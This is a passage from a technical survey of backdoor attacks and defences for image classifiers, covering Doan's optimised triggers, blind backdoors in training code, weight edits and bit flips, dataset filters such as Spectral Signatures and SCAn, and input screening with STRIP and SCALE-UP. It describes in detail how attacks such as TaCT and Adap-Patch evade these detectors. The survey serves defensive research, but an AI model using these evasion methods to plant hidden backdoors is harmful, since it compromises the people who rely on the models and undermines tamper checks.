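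ξ\* = the ξ that minimises Σ L(f_θ(T_ξ(x)), t)

with the condition that no pixel value changes by more than ε.

The first term of the upper level keeps the classifier accurate on clean images, and the second makes it give the target label t to triggered ones. Doan and colleagues weight the two terms equally. The levels depend on each other, because every change to the classifier changes which noise fools it best.

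Updating the classifier and the trigger generator at every step can stall training, so Doan and colleagues approximate the solution in two stages. For 50 passes through the data, the classifier trains on triggers from a fixed copy of the generator, while a second copy is updated and replaces the fixed one after each pass. They then freeze the generator and train only the classifier. Li and colleagues warn that optimised triggers transfer poorly to other models, but this hardly matters to an attacker who delivers the model the trigger was made for.

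With ε = 0.005, a pixel changes by little more than one step out of 255. The ASR still rounded to 100% on MNIST, CIFAR-10, GTSRB and Tiny ImageNet, and clean accuracy was about the same as WaNet's. In a human test like WaNet's, 50.4% of the answers were wrong, about what guessing would give. The figures for older attacks match the WaNet paper's to the decimal, so Doan and colleagues apparently copied them, and different people judged the new attack and the older ones. This probably doesn't change the ranking, because the gap between 28% and 50% is large.

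BppAttack, published in 2022, creates its trigger without a generator by reducing the number of colour values in an image, which shifts each pixel by at most about 5 steps. It relies on control of training to make the network respond to such a small change.

### Blind: malicious training code

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2020), in *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, considered an attacker who can only slip code into a software library. This attacker never sees the training data, the running program or the finished model. The victim trains on clean data on their own machine, but the library's function for computing the training error contains extra lines. These lines make triggered copies of the current images in memory and return a combined error:

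L_blind = α₀ · L(f(x), y) + α₁ · L(f(T(x)), t)

The attacker can't fix the weights α₀ and α₁ in advance, because good values depend on data and a model the attacker doesn't know. The code therefore computes them during training. It takes the gradient of each error and finds the non-negative weights, adding up to 1, that make the combined gradient as short as possible. A step against that gradient reduces both errors, unless they conflict completely.

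Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov trained an 18-layer ResNet on ImageNet with a nine-pixel trigger. Accuracy was 65.3% with or without the attack, and the attack success rate (ASR) was 99%. A single-pixel trigger, added while fine-tuning a ready-made network, also reached an ASR of 99% and lowered accuracy from 69.1% to 68.9%. They also used the method to plant a second task in a network that counts faces in a photograph. When one pixel was off, the network instead identified four particular people, with 62% accuracy.

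Nothing in the dataset reveals this attack, but anyone who reads the code carefully could find it. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov found that the automatic tests in three popular libraries checked only the shape of the error value, not whether it was correct. The attack also uses extra time and memory, which a user would notice only if they knew how much the training should normally need.

### Editing weights and flipping bits

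An attacker can add a backdoor to a trained model by editing its parameters directly. DFBA, the attack in *Data Free Backdoor Attacks*, changes a few of a classifier's parameters without any data, retraining or change to the architecture. Earlier methods of editing weights by hand needed some clean data to choose which weights to change. According to Xu and Koffas (2025), in *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space*, DFBA takes over one neuron in every layer except the last, and these neurons form a path from the trigger to the output.

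Bit-flip attacks target a model that is already in use. A computer stores each weight in binary, and flipping one of the leading bits can change the weight by a large amount. In an 8-bit integer, which has 256 possible values, flipping the top bit changes the value by 128. Attacks such as TBT and ProFlip search for a small set of bits in main memory that would create a backdoor if flipped together. The model file on disk stays the same, so its checksum would still match.

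Li and colleagues left all model-modifying attacks out of BackdoorBox because, they say, these attacks usually involve no poisoning, have "limited threat scenarios" and are already well developed. The toolbox is also built around making poisoned data and training on it, which a weight edit doesn't need. The point about limited scenarios is fair for bit flips, which require access to a running machine's memory, but less convincing for DFBA, because anyone who uploads a model to a public repository can edit it first. A defence that does well against every attack in BackdoorBox may therefore still fail against a backdoor inserted without training.

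### Measuring stealth in three spaces

Designers claim that nearly all of these attacks are stealthy, usually because people can't see the trigger or because some defences fail. Xu and Koffas tested 12 attacks against 17 defences and found a weakness that the designers had mostly overlooked. Attacks with invisible triggers, or with triggered images that blend in with clean ones in feature space, still relied on a few prominent neurons, so defences that prune or adjust weights could remove the backdoors.

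The Grond attack adds a faint universal adversarial pattern to correctly labelled images. During training, it repeatedly prunes channels (the outputs of single filters in a convolutional network) that react too strongly to changes in their input. This spreads the backdoor over many neurons.

*Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* (Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues, October 2026) measured the footprints of ten attacks in three places. The input-space footprint is the change to the image, the feature-space footprint is the separation between triggered and clean images inside the network, and the parameter-space footprint is the concentration of the backdoor in a few unusual channels. The experiments used CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet and Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, and mainly an 18-layer ResNet. Nine attacks ran on each dataset at two poisoning rates, usually 5% and 0.3%. DFBA,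 which has no poisoning rate, ran once on each dataset, bringing the total to 76 backdoored models.

The table gives each attack's average percentile among the models for the same dataset, where 0 is the smallest footprint.

| Attack | What the attacker controls | Input | Feature | Parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | data | 37 | 70 | 69 |
| Blended | data | 62 | 59 | 45 |
| WaNet | training | 31 | 56 | 69 |
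| BppAttack | training | 15 | 67 | 70 |
| Adap-Patch | data | 57 | 23 | 52 |
| Adap-Blend | data | 69 | 34 | 40 |
| Narcissus | data | 89 | 37 | 38 |
| Grond | training | 42 | 33 | 19 |
| DFST | training | 86 | 87 | 52 |
| DFBA | finished model | 27 | 100 | 91 |

Adap-Patch and Adap-Blend weaken the link between trigger and label, partly by leaving some triggered training images correctly labelled. DFST uses a style filter as its trigger.

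No attack keeps its changes small everywhere. BppAttack changes images least, but its effect inside the network is more conspicuous than that of most attacks. DFBA is the most extreme case. Its trigger is a small patch, but on CIFAR-10 the channel that responds most to the trigger changes by 413 units, compared with at most 14.3 for any other attack. Unlike DFBA, some weight edits designed by cryptographers should be impossible for any efficient test to find.

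WaNet shows how a single test can mislead. Nguyen and Tran ran a feature-space test on it, could not separate poisoned images from clean ones, and suggested that no small group of neurons dominated the backdoor. In the 2026 measurements by Tajalli and colleagues on CIFAR-10, WaNet's most responsive channel reacted more strongly than any other attack's except DFBA's. The suggestion therefore looks doubtful, although the models were not identical, since Tajalli and colleagues used BackdoorBench's version of WaNet at lower poisoning rates.

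Grond's result in parameter space also needs some caution. One of the measures, UCLC, estimates how strongly a channel can amplify changes in its input, and Grond prunes channels that amplify them strongly. Xu and another of Grond's designers also worked on the 2026 study. In all 15 training runs, Grond scored lower than 28 models with other backdoors on both UCLC and a combined measure that includes it. On the remaining measure, the change that the trigger causes in each channel, Grond's values overlapped with those of the other models.

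Tajalli and colleagues also checked whether different measures rank the attacks in the same order, using a correlation that runs from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones. Measures within a space agreed moderately well on average (0.66 for input, 0.57 for feature and 0.27 for parameter space). Input and parameter measures had a correlation of −0.24, which suggests that attacks with less detectable triggers tend to leave more detectable changes in the weights. With only ten attacks, however, the uncertainty interval runs from −0.41 to 0.07, so this trade-off may not be real, though there is much stronger evidence that measures in one space can't replace those in another.

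### When a failed attack looks stealthy

A failed backdoor attack can look stealthy because a network that never learned the backdoor shows very little trace of it. Lowering BppAttack's poisoning rate on Imagenette from 5% to 0.3% reduced its attack success rate (ASR) from 73.6% to 1.02%. The largest channel response to the trigger fell from 59.2 to 0.394, and the distance between triggered and clean images in feature space fell from 1.34 to 0.04. Judged by the last two measures alone, the failed attack would be among the stealthiest in the study.

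The problem also affects attacks that usually work. Tajalli and colleagues retrained WaNet on CIFAR-10 several times, changing only the random seed. Its attack success rate ranged from 63.6% to 99.8%, and its footprints were smaller in the two runs with the lowest rates.

To check whether failed attacks had distorted their results, they removed every model with an attack success rate below 60%, which left 61, and then every model below 80%, which left 51. BppAttack still had the smallest footprint in input space, Adap-Patch in feature space and Grond in parameter space. At the 80% threshold, Adap-Patch and Grond each had only one model left, so both were retrained to rule out a lucky run, and they kept most of their advantage.

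### What "stealthy" can mean

Each measurement supports a narrower claim than the word "stealthy" suggests.

| Measurement | Claim that a small footprint supports | Claim that it does not support |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel distances | The trigger changes the image little by that distance | People can't see the trigger |
| Perceptual scores | The image keeps its structure, or looks similar to a reference network | People who know the attack can't spot it |
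| Cluster scores (silhouette, CDBI) | Poisoned images lie near clean ones in a two-dimensional map of the features | The two groups overlap in the full feature space |
| Feature distance (DSWD) | Triggered test images have features similar to those of clean ones | The weights look normal |
| Channel sensitivity (UCLC) | No channel can greatly amplify its input | The trigger leaves no trace in the channels |
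| Channel response (TAC) | The trigger barely changes the last convolutional layer | Earlier layers contain no trace |
| Response and influence combined (TUP) | Channels in the last convolutional layer are, on average, not both responsive and influential | No single channel carries the backdoor |
| Failure of a particular defence | That defence fails in the tested setting | Other defences fail too |

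Even two pixel distances can rank attacks differently. On CIFAR-10, the BadNets patch changes the image less than BppAttack does when summed over all pixels (13.2 against 24.6), but its largest single change is about 40 times as large. The averaged percentiles hide this difference. They put DFBA's patch at 27 and WaNet at 31, although people in the WaNet experiment found patches much easier to spot than warps. LIRA's claim to be invisible is based on a test with people, which is better evidence than any of the pixel distances. Tajalli and colleagues did not measure LIRA, Input-Aware or Blind, so their study does not show how conspicuous these attacks are inside the network.

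How noticeable an attack seems also depends on whether the experimenter measures training or test images. Narcissus changes CIFAR-10 pixels by up to 6% of the scale in training and 19% at test time, so it is much harder to notice in the training data.

A defender may still miss a backdoor that has a large footprint. UCLC can be computed from the model's weights alone, but all the other measures require the trigger or a list of the poisoned images, which a researcher has and a defender normally doesn't.

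## Detecting poisoned training examples and triggered inputs

A detector must rely on an assumption about how a network treats poisoned or triggered images. Some detectors filter the training set before the developer trains the final model, and others screen each input to a deployed model. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025), a review of 183 defence papers, calls the first kind offline and the second online.

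### Why poisoned images might stand apart

A backdoored network outputs "ship" for both a real ship and a triggered frog labelled "ship", but it detects a hull in the first and the trigger in the second. Most dataset filters assume that this difference shows in feature space, so that poisoned and clean images labelled "ship" form two separate groups, while each unpoisoned class forms only one. Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) call this the latent separability assumption in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*.

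They expect this for two reasons. First, the trigger has to outweigh everything in the picture that looks like a frog, so the network learns an unusually strong signal for it. Second, the network has learned two almost unrelated tasks, and nothing in training encourages it to represent them alike.

An experiment by Tang, Wang and colleagues (2019) in *Demon in the Variant* supports the first reason. They poisoned 200 GTSRB images, about 0.5% of the dataset, all from a single class. When they pasted the trigger onto random images that belonged to no class, the network predicted the target label 98.7% of the time. When the trigger was on real signs from all classes, it did so only 54.6% of the time, presumably because the signs' features competed with the trigger.

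### Activation Clustering

*Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) uses the assumption to build a filter that needs no clean data. The defender trains a network on the untrusted dataset and records the output of its last hidden layer for every training image. For each class, the defender compresses these outputs to ten dimensions and uses the k-means algorithm to divide them into two groups around two centres.

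K-means returns two groups even when the class is clean, so the defender still has to decide whether either one is poison. Chen and colleagues tried three tests:

- **Size.** Clean classes usually split fairly evenly, while a poisoned group is about as large as the poisoned share of the class. But some clean classes split 30 to 70, and a class with 30% poison split 29 to 71.
- **Silhouette score.** This measures how well two groups fit the points. Clean classes scored 0.11 or less. Most poisoned classes scored higher, but two of the ten scored 0.10 and 0.09.
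- **Reclassification.** The defender removes one group, trains a new network on the rest and uses it to classify the removed images. If more of them receive some other class than receive their own label, the group counts as poison. This was the most reliable test, but it requires more training.

On MNIST with 10% of each class poisoned, the clustering put 99.97% of images in the right group. Clustering the raw pixels got only 58.6% right, so the separation comes from what the network has learned. Chen and colleagues also merged the digits 7, 8 and 9 into one class to test whether natural subgroups would confuse the method, and it still scored about 99.9%. They saw no obvious way for a data supplier to evade it.

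### Spectral Signatures

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, look for a direction in feature space along which a class is unusually spread out. For each class, the procedure is:

1. Compute the feature vector R(x) of every image and subtract the class average R̄.
2. Find the top singular vector v, the direction of length 1 along which the centred vectors spread most.
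3. Give each image the score τ = ((R(x) − R̄) · v)².
4. Remove the images with the highest scores, 1.5 times as many as the largest number of poisoned images the defender expects.

The defender then trains a new network on what remains.

In this example, a class has four clean images and one poisoned image, and the network has only two features. The five points below have an average of (2, 2) and spread most along the diagonal, so v = (0.71, 0.71).

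| Image | Features | After centring | Position along v | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean A | (0, 0) | (−2, −2) | −2.83 | 8 |
| Clean B | (1, 1) | (−1, −1) | −1.41 | 2 |
| Clean C | (0, 2) | (−2, 0) | −1.41 | 2 |
| Clean D | (2, 0) | (0, −2) | −1.41 | 2 |
| Poisoned | (7, 7) | (5, 5) | 7.07 | 50 |

The poisoned image has by far the highest score. A defender who expects one poisoned image would remove either one or two images, depending on rounding. If they removed two, the second would be clean image A.

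If the poisoned image is moved to (2, 2), next to the clean ones, the average becomes (1, 1) and the points spread equally in every direction, so the choice of v is arbitrary. Along the same diagonal, the poisoned image ties with A at a score of 2. Along the other diagonal, C and D score 2 and the poisoned image scores 0, so the filter would remove clean images and keep the poisoned one.

Tran and colleagues proved that the method can separate the two groups if their averages are far enough apart:

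‖μ_clean − μ_poisoned‖² ≥ 6σ² / β

Here σ² is an upper limit on the variance of either group in any direction, and β is the poisoned share of the class. For the guarantee to hold, the averages must be at least 7.7σ apart when β = 10% and 24.5σ apart when β = 1%, so the condition is harder to meet when poison is rarer. The method may still work at smaller distances.

In tests on CIFAR-10, they added 250 or 500 mislabelled images to one class. With 250, the filter removed every poisoned image in nine of the 18 runs listed. In the worst run it left 57, but the original attack had an ASR of only 74.2%, so the network may not have learned the trigger strongly enough to leave a clear trace. After retraining, the ASR was never more than 1.5 percentage points above that of a network trained on clean data.

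The filter also discards a lot of clean data. The defender doesn't know the target label, so the filter removes images from every class. A defender who expects 250 poisoned images removes 375 from each of the ten classes, 3,750 in total, of which at least 3,500 are clean. Clean accuracy nevertheless stayed between 92% and 94%.

### SCAn and triggers that work on one class

Activation Clustering and Spectral Signatures both examine one class at a time. Tang and colleagues designed TaCT, an attack that makes the clean and poisoned images within the target class overlap. Its trigger works only on images from a chosen source class. As well as the usual mislabelled images, the attacker adds "cover images" from other classes, which carry the trigger but keep their correct labels. The network therefore has to combine the trigger with the features of the source class.

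On GTSRB, with 2% mislabelled images and 0.1% cover images, the trigger worked on 97.0% of images from the source class and 12.1% of other images. When Tang and colleagues set Activation Clustering to catch 95% of poisoned classes, it wrongly flagged 77.5% of clean classes. At the same setting against ordinary backdoors, it flagged no clean classes.

Their own detector, SCAn, compares classes with each other. It treats a feature vector as the sum of two parts:

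r = μ_c + e

The first part, μ_c, is the centre of class c. The second, e, is variation such as lighting or pose, and SCAn assumes that it has the same distribution in every class. The defender estimates this distribution from a small set of clean images. SCAn then tests whether one centre or two centres, μ₁ and μ₂, better explain the vectors in each class. Its statistic is

J = Σ [ d²(r, μ_c) − d²(r, μ_own) ]

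where μ_own is the centre of the group to which SCAn has assigned r, and d is a distance scaled by the normal variation. J is large when dividing the class brings its images much closer to their centres. SCAn rescales J and measures how far each class lies from the median of all classes, in units of the typical deviation. It flags a class when the result exceeds e² ≈ 7.39 (here e is the mathematical constant).

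Against TaCT on GTSRB, SCAn caught 95% of poisoned classes and wrongly flagged 0.15% of clean ones. The main tests used a clean set 10% the size of the dataset, but 0.3% was enough in one experiment. With a 1% set, SCAn began to miss poisoned classes when the attacker used eight or more triggers with different targets. The comparison with the median also fails if the attacker poisons more than half of the classes, though poisoning that many on ImageNet reduced clean accuracy from 76.3% to 71.1%.

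Tang and colleagues also tried to evade SCAn by adjusting the trigger automatically. They made no meaningful progress in 10,000 rounds, which took a month on two graphics processors. However, the search kept the rest of TaCT fixed.

### Adap-Patch and Adap-Blend

Hidden-trigger attacks had already produced a case without much separation between poisoned and clean examples. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested Spectral Signatures on 800 images, 100 of them poisoned. The test specified which class was poisoned and let the method remove 135 images, but for most pairs of classes it found none of the poisoned ones.

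Qi and colleagues then designed two dirty-label attacks to break the assumption. The attacker adds a trigger to images from all classes and divides them at random into two sets. One set receives the target label, and the other keeps its correct labels. A network that relied on the trigger alone would misclassify images in the second set, so it has to use the trigger and the original content together. This brings the poisoned images closer to the clean ones in feature space.

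The correctly labelled images also weaken the backdoor, so the attacker uses a weaker trigger in training than at test time:

- **Adap-Blend** divides a picture into 16 pieces and blends a random half of them into each training image at a strength of 0.15. At test time it uses the whole picture at 0.2. The two sets are the same size.
- **Adap-Patch** adds one of four faint patches to each training image and two of them at full strength at test time. It uses twice as many correctly labelled images as mislabelled ones.

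The variety in the training triggers also scatters the poisoned images, making them harder to find as a cluster.

Qi and colleagues tested the attacks on CIFAR-10 with 150 mislabelled images, or 0.3% of the dataset. They ran four filters, including SPECTRE, a later method based on robust statistics. Each cell of the table gives the percentage of mislabelled images that the filter removed, then the ASR after retraining, both averaged over three runs.

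| Attack | ASR without a filter | Spectral Signatures | Activation Clustering | SCAn | SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 99.9 | 98.0 / 1.3 | 100.0 / 1.1 | 99.1 / 1.0 | 100.0 / 0.8 |
| Blended | 89.0 | 53.8 / 58.6 | 0.0 / 87.8 | 0.0 / 87.8 | 96.4 / 5.7 |
| ISSBA | 95.3 | 63.5 / 1.1 | 0.0 / 95.3 | 91.8 / 0.9 | 100.0 / 1.0 |
| Adap-Blend | 76.5 | 13.3 / 62.0 | 0.0 / 76.0 | 0.0 / 78.2 | 6.9 / 69.0 |
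| Adap-Patch | 97.5 | 10.0 / 93.1 | 0.0 / 97.5 | 0.0 / 97.5 | 0.0 / 94.8 |

Activation Clustering and SCAn also missed the ordinary Blended attack completely, so at this low poisoning rate an attacker doesn't need a special design to evade them. SPECTRE's results are stronger evidence against the assumption, because it removed nearly all the poison from the older attacks and almost none from the new ones.

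Without the correctly labelled images, SPECTRE removed 67.3% of Adap-Blend's mislabelled images. With 200 or more of them, it removed none, but the ASR gradually fell, reaching 56.5% with 450. The attacks also became easier to detect as the number of mislabelled images grew towards 1,000. Even in the successful attacks, poisoned and clean images did not overlap completely in feature space, and someone who already knew which were poisoned could still see a difference.

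### How a few missed images keep the backdoor alive

In the Blended experiment, Spectral Signatures removed 53.8% of the 150 poisoned images and left about 69. It also removed roughly 2,200 clean images, so poisoned images made up about 0.15% of the filtered dataset. A network trained on that dataset still had an attack success rate of 58.6%.

This is plausible because the attack needs few poisoned images. When Qi and colleagues poisoned only 50 images and used no filter, the ASR was 69.7%. A filter that caught 90% of 500 poisoned images would also leave 50. Those 50 might be less effective than a random 50, since a filter tends to remove the images with the strongest traces, but the defender can't count on this.

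The number of poisoned examples a filter can miss and still prevent a backdoor depends heavily on the attack. Spectral Signatures left about 55 poisoned images from ISSBA and 56 from TaCT. After retraining, the ASR was 1.1% for ISSBA and 96.4% for TaCT. A detection rate alone is therefore weak evidence that a filter has stopped an attack, and experimenters need to retrain the network and measure the ASR.

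### Later detectors

Some newer methods interfere with training to make poisoned examples easier to find. Anti-Backdoor Learning (ABL), for example, isolates suspicious images during training, and Meta-Sift searches for a clean subset of the data rather than for the poisoned images.

*SCR* (2026), published in November, keeps the features of a network trained on the suspect data but first removes what clean images can explain. For an image with features z, it uses clean features c₁, c₂, … from the same class and chooses non-negative weights w that add up to 1, so that their weighted average is close to z. The remainder,

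z − Σ wᵢcᵢ

should contain less of the natural variation within the class. SCR then looks for a shift that many remainders share. Its experiments covered twelve attacks, three datasets and eight rival detectors. The method still depends on the poisoned images having something in common, so triggers designed to scatter them, like those of Adap-Blend, are an important test for it.

The older filters sometimes do much better than Qi and colleagues found. *RPP* (2026), which proposes a detector for datasets with uneven classes, reports that Spectral Signatures caught 85.9% of Adap-Patch images and Activation Clustering caught 91.7%, with false-positive rates just under 7%. Qi and colleagues reported detection rates of 10.0% and 0.0%. A difference in the amount of poison could explain this, since their attacks become easier to detect as it increases. If so, a claim that a defence resists Adap-Patch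 means little without the number of poisoned images.

The same comparison includes Narcissus, the clean-label attack with an optimised trigger. Spectral Signatures caught 12.1% of its poisoned images and Activation Clustering caught 9.3%. ASSET, a detector that trains networks to respond differently to clean and poisoned data, caught 92.1%. Against Adap-Patch, however, ASSET caught only 55.7% of the poisoned images and wrongly flagged 21.3% of the clean ones.

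*Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) tunes the Spectral Signatures defence for models that process program code rather than images. In that setting, a 1% poisoning rate was enough for an attack success rate (ASR) of 100%.

### STRIP: overlaying other images

A user who has only the finished model can still check each input for a trigger. In *STRIP*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019) assume that a trigger determines the prediction even when the defender blends another picture into the input. A clean picture of a ship, blended in turn with pictures of a cat, a truck and a frog, should produce varied or uncertain predictions. If the ship picture contains a trigger, the network should keep predicting the target label.

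STRIP blends the input with N clean images and measures the uncertainty of each prediction by its entropy. If pᵢ is the probability that the network gives to class i, then

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

The entropy is 0 when the network assigns all the probability to one class and 3.32 when it assigns equal probability to ten classes. STRIP averages H over the N blends and rejects the input if the average is at or below a threshold. To set the threshold, the defender runs the same test on clean images, fits a normal distribution to their average entropies and picks the value that would reject a chosen share of clean inputs. On CIFAR-10 with one trigger, clean inputs had a mean entropy of 0.97 and a standard deviation of 0.30, so a threshold of 0.28 would reject about 1% of them.

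At that 1% setting, STRIP caught every triggered input in the main tests on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, but missed 1.85% of those with a small square on MNIST. With N = 10, the check took 6.1 milliseconds, compared with 4.6 for an ordinary prediction.

TaCT defeats STRIP because its trigger works only together with features of the source class, which STRIP's overlay obscures. Tang and colleagues report that, to catch 95% of triggered inputs on GTSRB, STRIP had to reject 75.4% of clean inputs under TaCT, compared with 1.8% under an ordinary backdoor. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. WaNet and ISSBA also defeat STRIP, probably because blending in a second image destroys their delicate patterns. *SCALE-UP* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2023) reports that STRIP's AUROC on CIFAR-10 was 0.989 for BadNets, 0.475 for WaNet and 0.498 for ISSBA. AUROC is the probability that a detector rates a random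 triggered input as more suspicious than a random clean one, so guessing gives 0.5.

Gao and colleagues also designed an adaptive attack. They overlaid triggered training images with clean ones and gave the results random labels, which trained the network to make uncertain predictions on such blends. The ASR was still 99.95%, and triggered and clean inputs now had similar entropies. But the entropy of clean inputs rose above 3.0, close to the maximum, so a defender who checked it would have reason to suspect the model.

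### SCALE-UP: multiplying the pixels

Guo and colleagues proposed a test that needs only the predicted labels. They noticed that when they multiplied all of an image's pixel values, a backdoored network's prediction soon changed for clean images but usually stayed the same for triggered ones. This is easy to understand for the white square of BadNets, because multiplying by 3 turns every pixel above a third of full brightness white, which washes out much of the picture but leaves the square unchanged.

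SCALE-UP multiplies the image by each number in a set S, such as {3, 5, 7, 9, 11}, and cuts off values above the maximum. Its score is the share of the scaled images that keep the original label:

SPC(x) = (number of n in S for which f(n · x) = f(x)) / |S|

The defence rejects an input if its score is above a threshold. If a network labels an image "ship" and gives the same label to four of the five scaled versions, the score is 0.8, and a threshold of 0.5 would reject it. Clean images from some classes also tend to keep their labels when scaled, which causes false alarms. A second version therefore adjusts the score using a few clean images from each class.

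Without clean images, SCALE-UP had an AUROC of 0.971 for BadNets, 0.918 for WaNet and 0.945 for ISSBA on CIFAR-10. Guo and colleagues support the method with a theorem about a simplified network, but it applies as the number of poisoned images approaches the number of clean ones. Normal attacks poison far fewer images, so the experiments are better evidence than the theorem.

An attacker can defeat the test by training the network to give scaled triggered images their correct labels. Guo and colleagues did this with BadNets, and the AUROC fell to 0.467. A little random noise on the input greatly reduced the new backdoor's ASR, but a defender would have to add the noise as a separate defence. *Backdoor Attack with Invisible Triggers Based on Model Architecture Modification* (2024) reports that the test also failed against an attack that alters the network's structure. Clean and triggered images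 had very similar scores, although the comparison used only 20 images from one class.

### What each check needs and what mistakes cost

| Method | When it runs | What the defender needs |
|---|---|---|
| Activation Clustering | before final training | the training set and the features of a network trained on it |
| Spectral Signatures | before final training | the same, plus an upper limit on the number of poisoned images |
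| SCAn | before final training or during use | the features of the images it checks, plus clean images |
| SCR | before final training | the training set and its features, plus clean images |
| STRIP | during use | class probabilities and clean images |
| SCALE-UP | during use | predicted labels, plus clean images in one version |

When a dataset filter makes a false positive, the developer loses a clean training image, which often does little harm. When Qi and colleagues tested Spectral Signatures on a dataset with no poison, it removed 15% of the images, and accuracy fell from 92.0% to 90.9%. The loss could matter more for rare kinds of images, since unusual clean images are the most likely to look like outliers. Missing a poisoned image is more serious because it stays in the dataset, and enough misses give the attacker a backdoor that works on any number of future inputs.

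With live screening, a false positive means rejecting a legitimate input. Suppose a service receives 10,000 images a day and ten carry a trigger. At a false-positive rate of 1%, it would reject about 100 clean images a day, so even if it caught all ten triggered images, fewer than one in ten rejected images would carry a trigger. In the *RPP* comparison, SCALE-UP caught every BadNets image but also flagged 19.3% of clean ones, which for this service would mean rejecting about 1,900 clean images a day. Rejecting an image of a stop sign may also be dangerous if a car has no other way to recognise the sign.

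Each miss in live screening lets one attack through. Screening doesn't remove the backdoor from the model, so the attacker can try again whether or not the detector catches the input. Tang and colleagues estimate that the live version of SCAn also has to process about 50 triggered images before it can reliably detect more.

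## Detecting whether a trained model has a backdoor

Someone who downloads a trained model has no training data to filter, and screening the model's inputs would leave the backdoor in place. They have to judge from the model itself whether it is safe before using it. They usually have the weights and some clean images, but no triggered images, and they don't know which target label an attacker might have chosen.

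Many detectors try to reconstruct the trigger. They assume that an unusually small change makes a backdoored model assign the target label to every input. For example, an attacker would normally have to alter a large part of each picture to make a clean model classify every traffic sign as a speed limit, but a small square is enough if the model has a BadNets backdoor.

### Neural Cleanse

*Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) introduced the form of this search that most later methods adapt. The defender treats each label t in turn as a possible target and looks for one trigger that works on all the clean images. As in the Input-Aware attack, the trigger consists of a pattern p and a mask m, whose values run from 0 (pixel unchanged) to 1 (pixel replaced), but here both are the same for every image. The search looks for the mask and pattern that minimise

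Σ L(f(T(x)), t) + λ · |m|

The first term is small when the model labels the altered images as t. In the second term, |m| is the sum of the mask's values, so this term penalises larger triggers. Without this penalty, the search could cover every image with a picture of class t. The defender adjusts the weight λ during the search so that the trigger still works on more than 99% of the images.

The defender repeats the search for every label and checks whether any label's mask is abnormally small. For example, a ten-class model might give mask sizes of 25, 95, 98, 100, 101, 103, 104, 106, 108 and 110.

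1. The median size is 102.
2. The distances from the median are 77, 7, 4, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, 6 and 8. The median of these distances, called the median absolute deviation, is 4.
3. Multiplying by 1.4826 makes this figure comparable to a standard deviation for normally distributed data. The result is about 5.9.
4. The smallest mask lies 77 below the median, so its anomaly index is 77 / 5.9, or about 13.

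Neural Cleanse flags a label if its index is above 2 and its mask is smaller than the median. Here it flags only the first label, since the next smallest mask has an index of 1.2. With an ordinary mean and standard deviation, the smallest mask would score about 2.8, because the outlier itself makes the standard deviation much larger.

Wang and colleagues tested six backdoored models. Four had BadNets triggers and recognised digits, traffic signs or faces. The other two were face-recognition models with triggers designed to excite particular neurons. All six had an anomaly index above 3, and their clean counterparts all scored below 2.

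The reconstructed trigger sometimes differed from the attacker's. On MNIST, a white square of 16 pixels was reconstructed as a mask of size 12 in the same place. For the two models with neuron-based triggers, the reconstructions appeared elsewhere in the image and were much smaller than the originals (311 against 3,481 in one case), because the search had found an easier way to activate the same backdoor. Such a reconstruction is good enough for detection, but it can cause problems for a defender who uses it to repair the model.

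The method is slow when there are many labels. Testing a face-recognition model with 1,283 labels took 14.6 seconds per label, or 5.2 hours in total. Wang and colleagues reduced this to 1.3 hours by stopping each search early, then completing the search only for the most suspicious labels and a random sample of the others.

### How the small-mask premise fails

A larger trigger needs a larger mask, which stands out less from the masks of clean labels. On GTSRB, Neural Cleanse no longer detected the backdoor once the white square was larger than 14 × 14 pixels, about 19% of the image. The limit was 18% on MNIST and 39% on the face dataset with 1,283 people. Wang and colleagues explain the higher limit by the number of classes. With more classes, it takes a larger change to push every image into one of them, so the clean masks are bigger.

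An attacker can also plant backdoors for many labels at once, which can make the test fail. If four of the ten masks in the example above had a size of 25, each would still score 7.4. With five, the median would drop to 64 and their score to 0.7, so the test would find nothing. In real models, the test fails when a smaller share of labels is infected, because mask sizes vary more. Detection worked for up to three infected labels on MNIST and eight of the 43 on GTSRB. With more than eight on GTSRB, every infected label still had a smaller mask than every uninfected one, so a person looking at the sizes might have noticed two groups.

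Triggers that work only on one source class, like those of TaCT, also violate the premise, because no small change affects every input. The defender can search separately for each pair of source and target labels. This worked for Wang and colleagues on one pair of digits, but on GTSRB it would take 1,806 searches instead of 43. WaNet's warp and Input-Aware's changing patterns are even harder to find, because neither is a fixed pattern that a mask and a single picture can represent.

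The premise can also be true of a model that nobody has attacked. In the backdoored face model with 1,283 labels, Neural Cleanse flagged 23 uninfected labels as well as the real target. Wang and colleagues consider these warnings useful because the labels really are easier to attack, but, like other natural backdoors, such labels are not evidence of tampering. The outlier test also measures a mask's size only relative to the masks for other labels. If the smallest mask in the example were 89 instead of 25, its index would be 2.2 and Neural Cleanse would flag it, although it would be only 13% smaller than the median.

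### Looking for triggers outside the pixels

Several newer methods keep the idea of reconstruction but drop the assumption that the trigger is a fixed patch of pixels. FeatureRE, which Wang, Mei and colleagues, in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, proposed in 2022, looks for the trigger's effect in feature space. A year later, Wang, Mei and colleagues (2023), in *UNICORN*, made the search more general by learning the space as well as the trigger. One network, P, converts the image into another representation, and a second, Q, converts it back:

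T(x) = Q( (1 − m) · P(x) + m · p )

A warp or a colour filter changes every pixel, but might be a small change in a suitable representation. Unicorn therefore learns a function P that maps images into a new space and a function Q that maps them back. Because P and Q could learn to produce almost anything, Unicorn adds three constraints. Q must approximately undo P, the mask can cover only about 10% of the new space, and the altered image must still look like the original.

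The last restriction assumes that a backdoor's trigger determines the prediction whatever else the image contains. Unicorn selects a small part of a triggered image's features, combines it with the remaining features of a different, clean image, and requires the network still to predict t. In one set of tests, the reconstructed triggers worked on 94% of images on average with this restriction and 65% without it.

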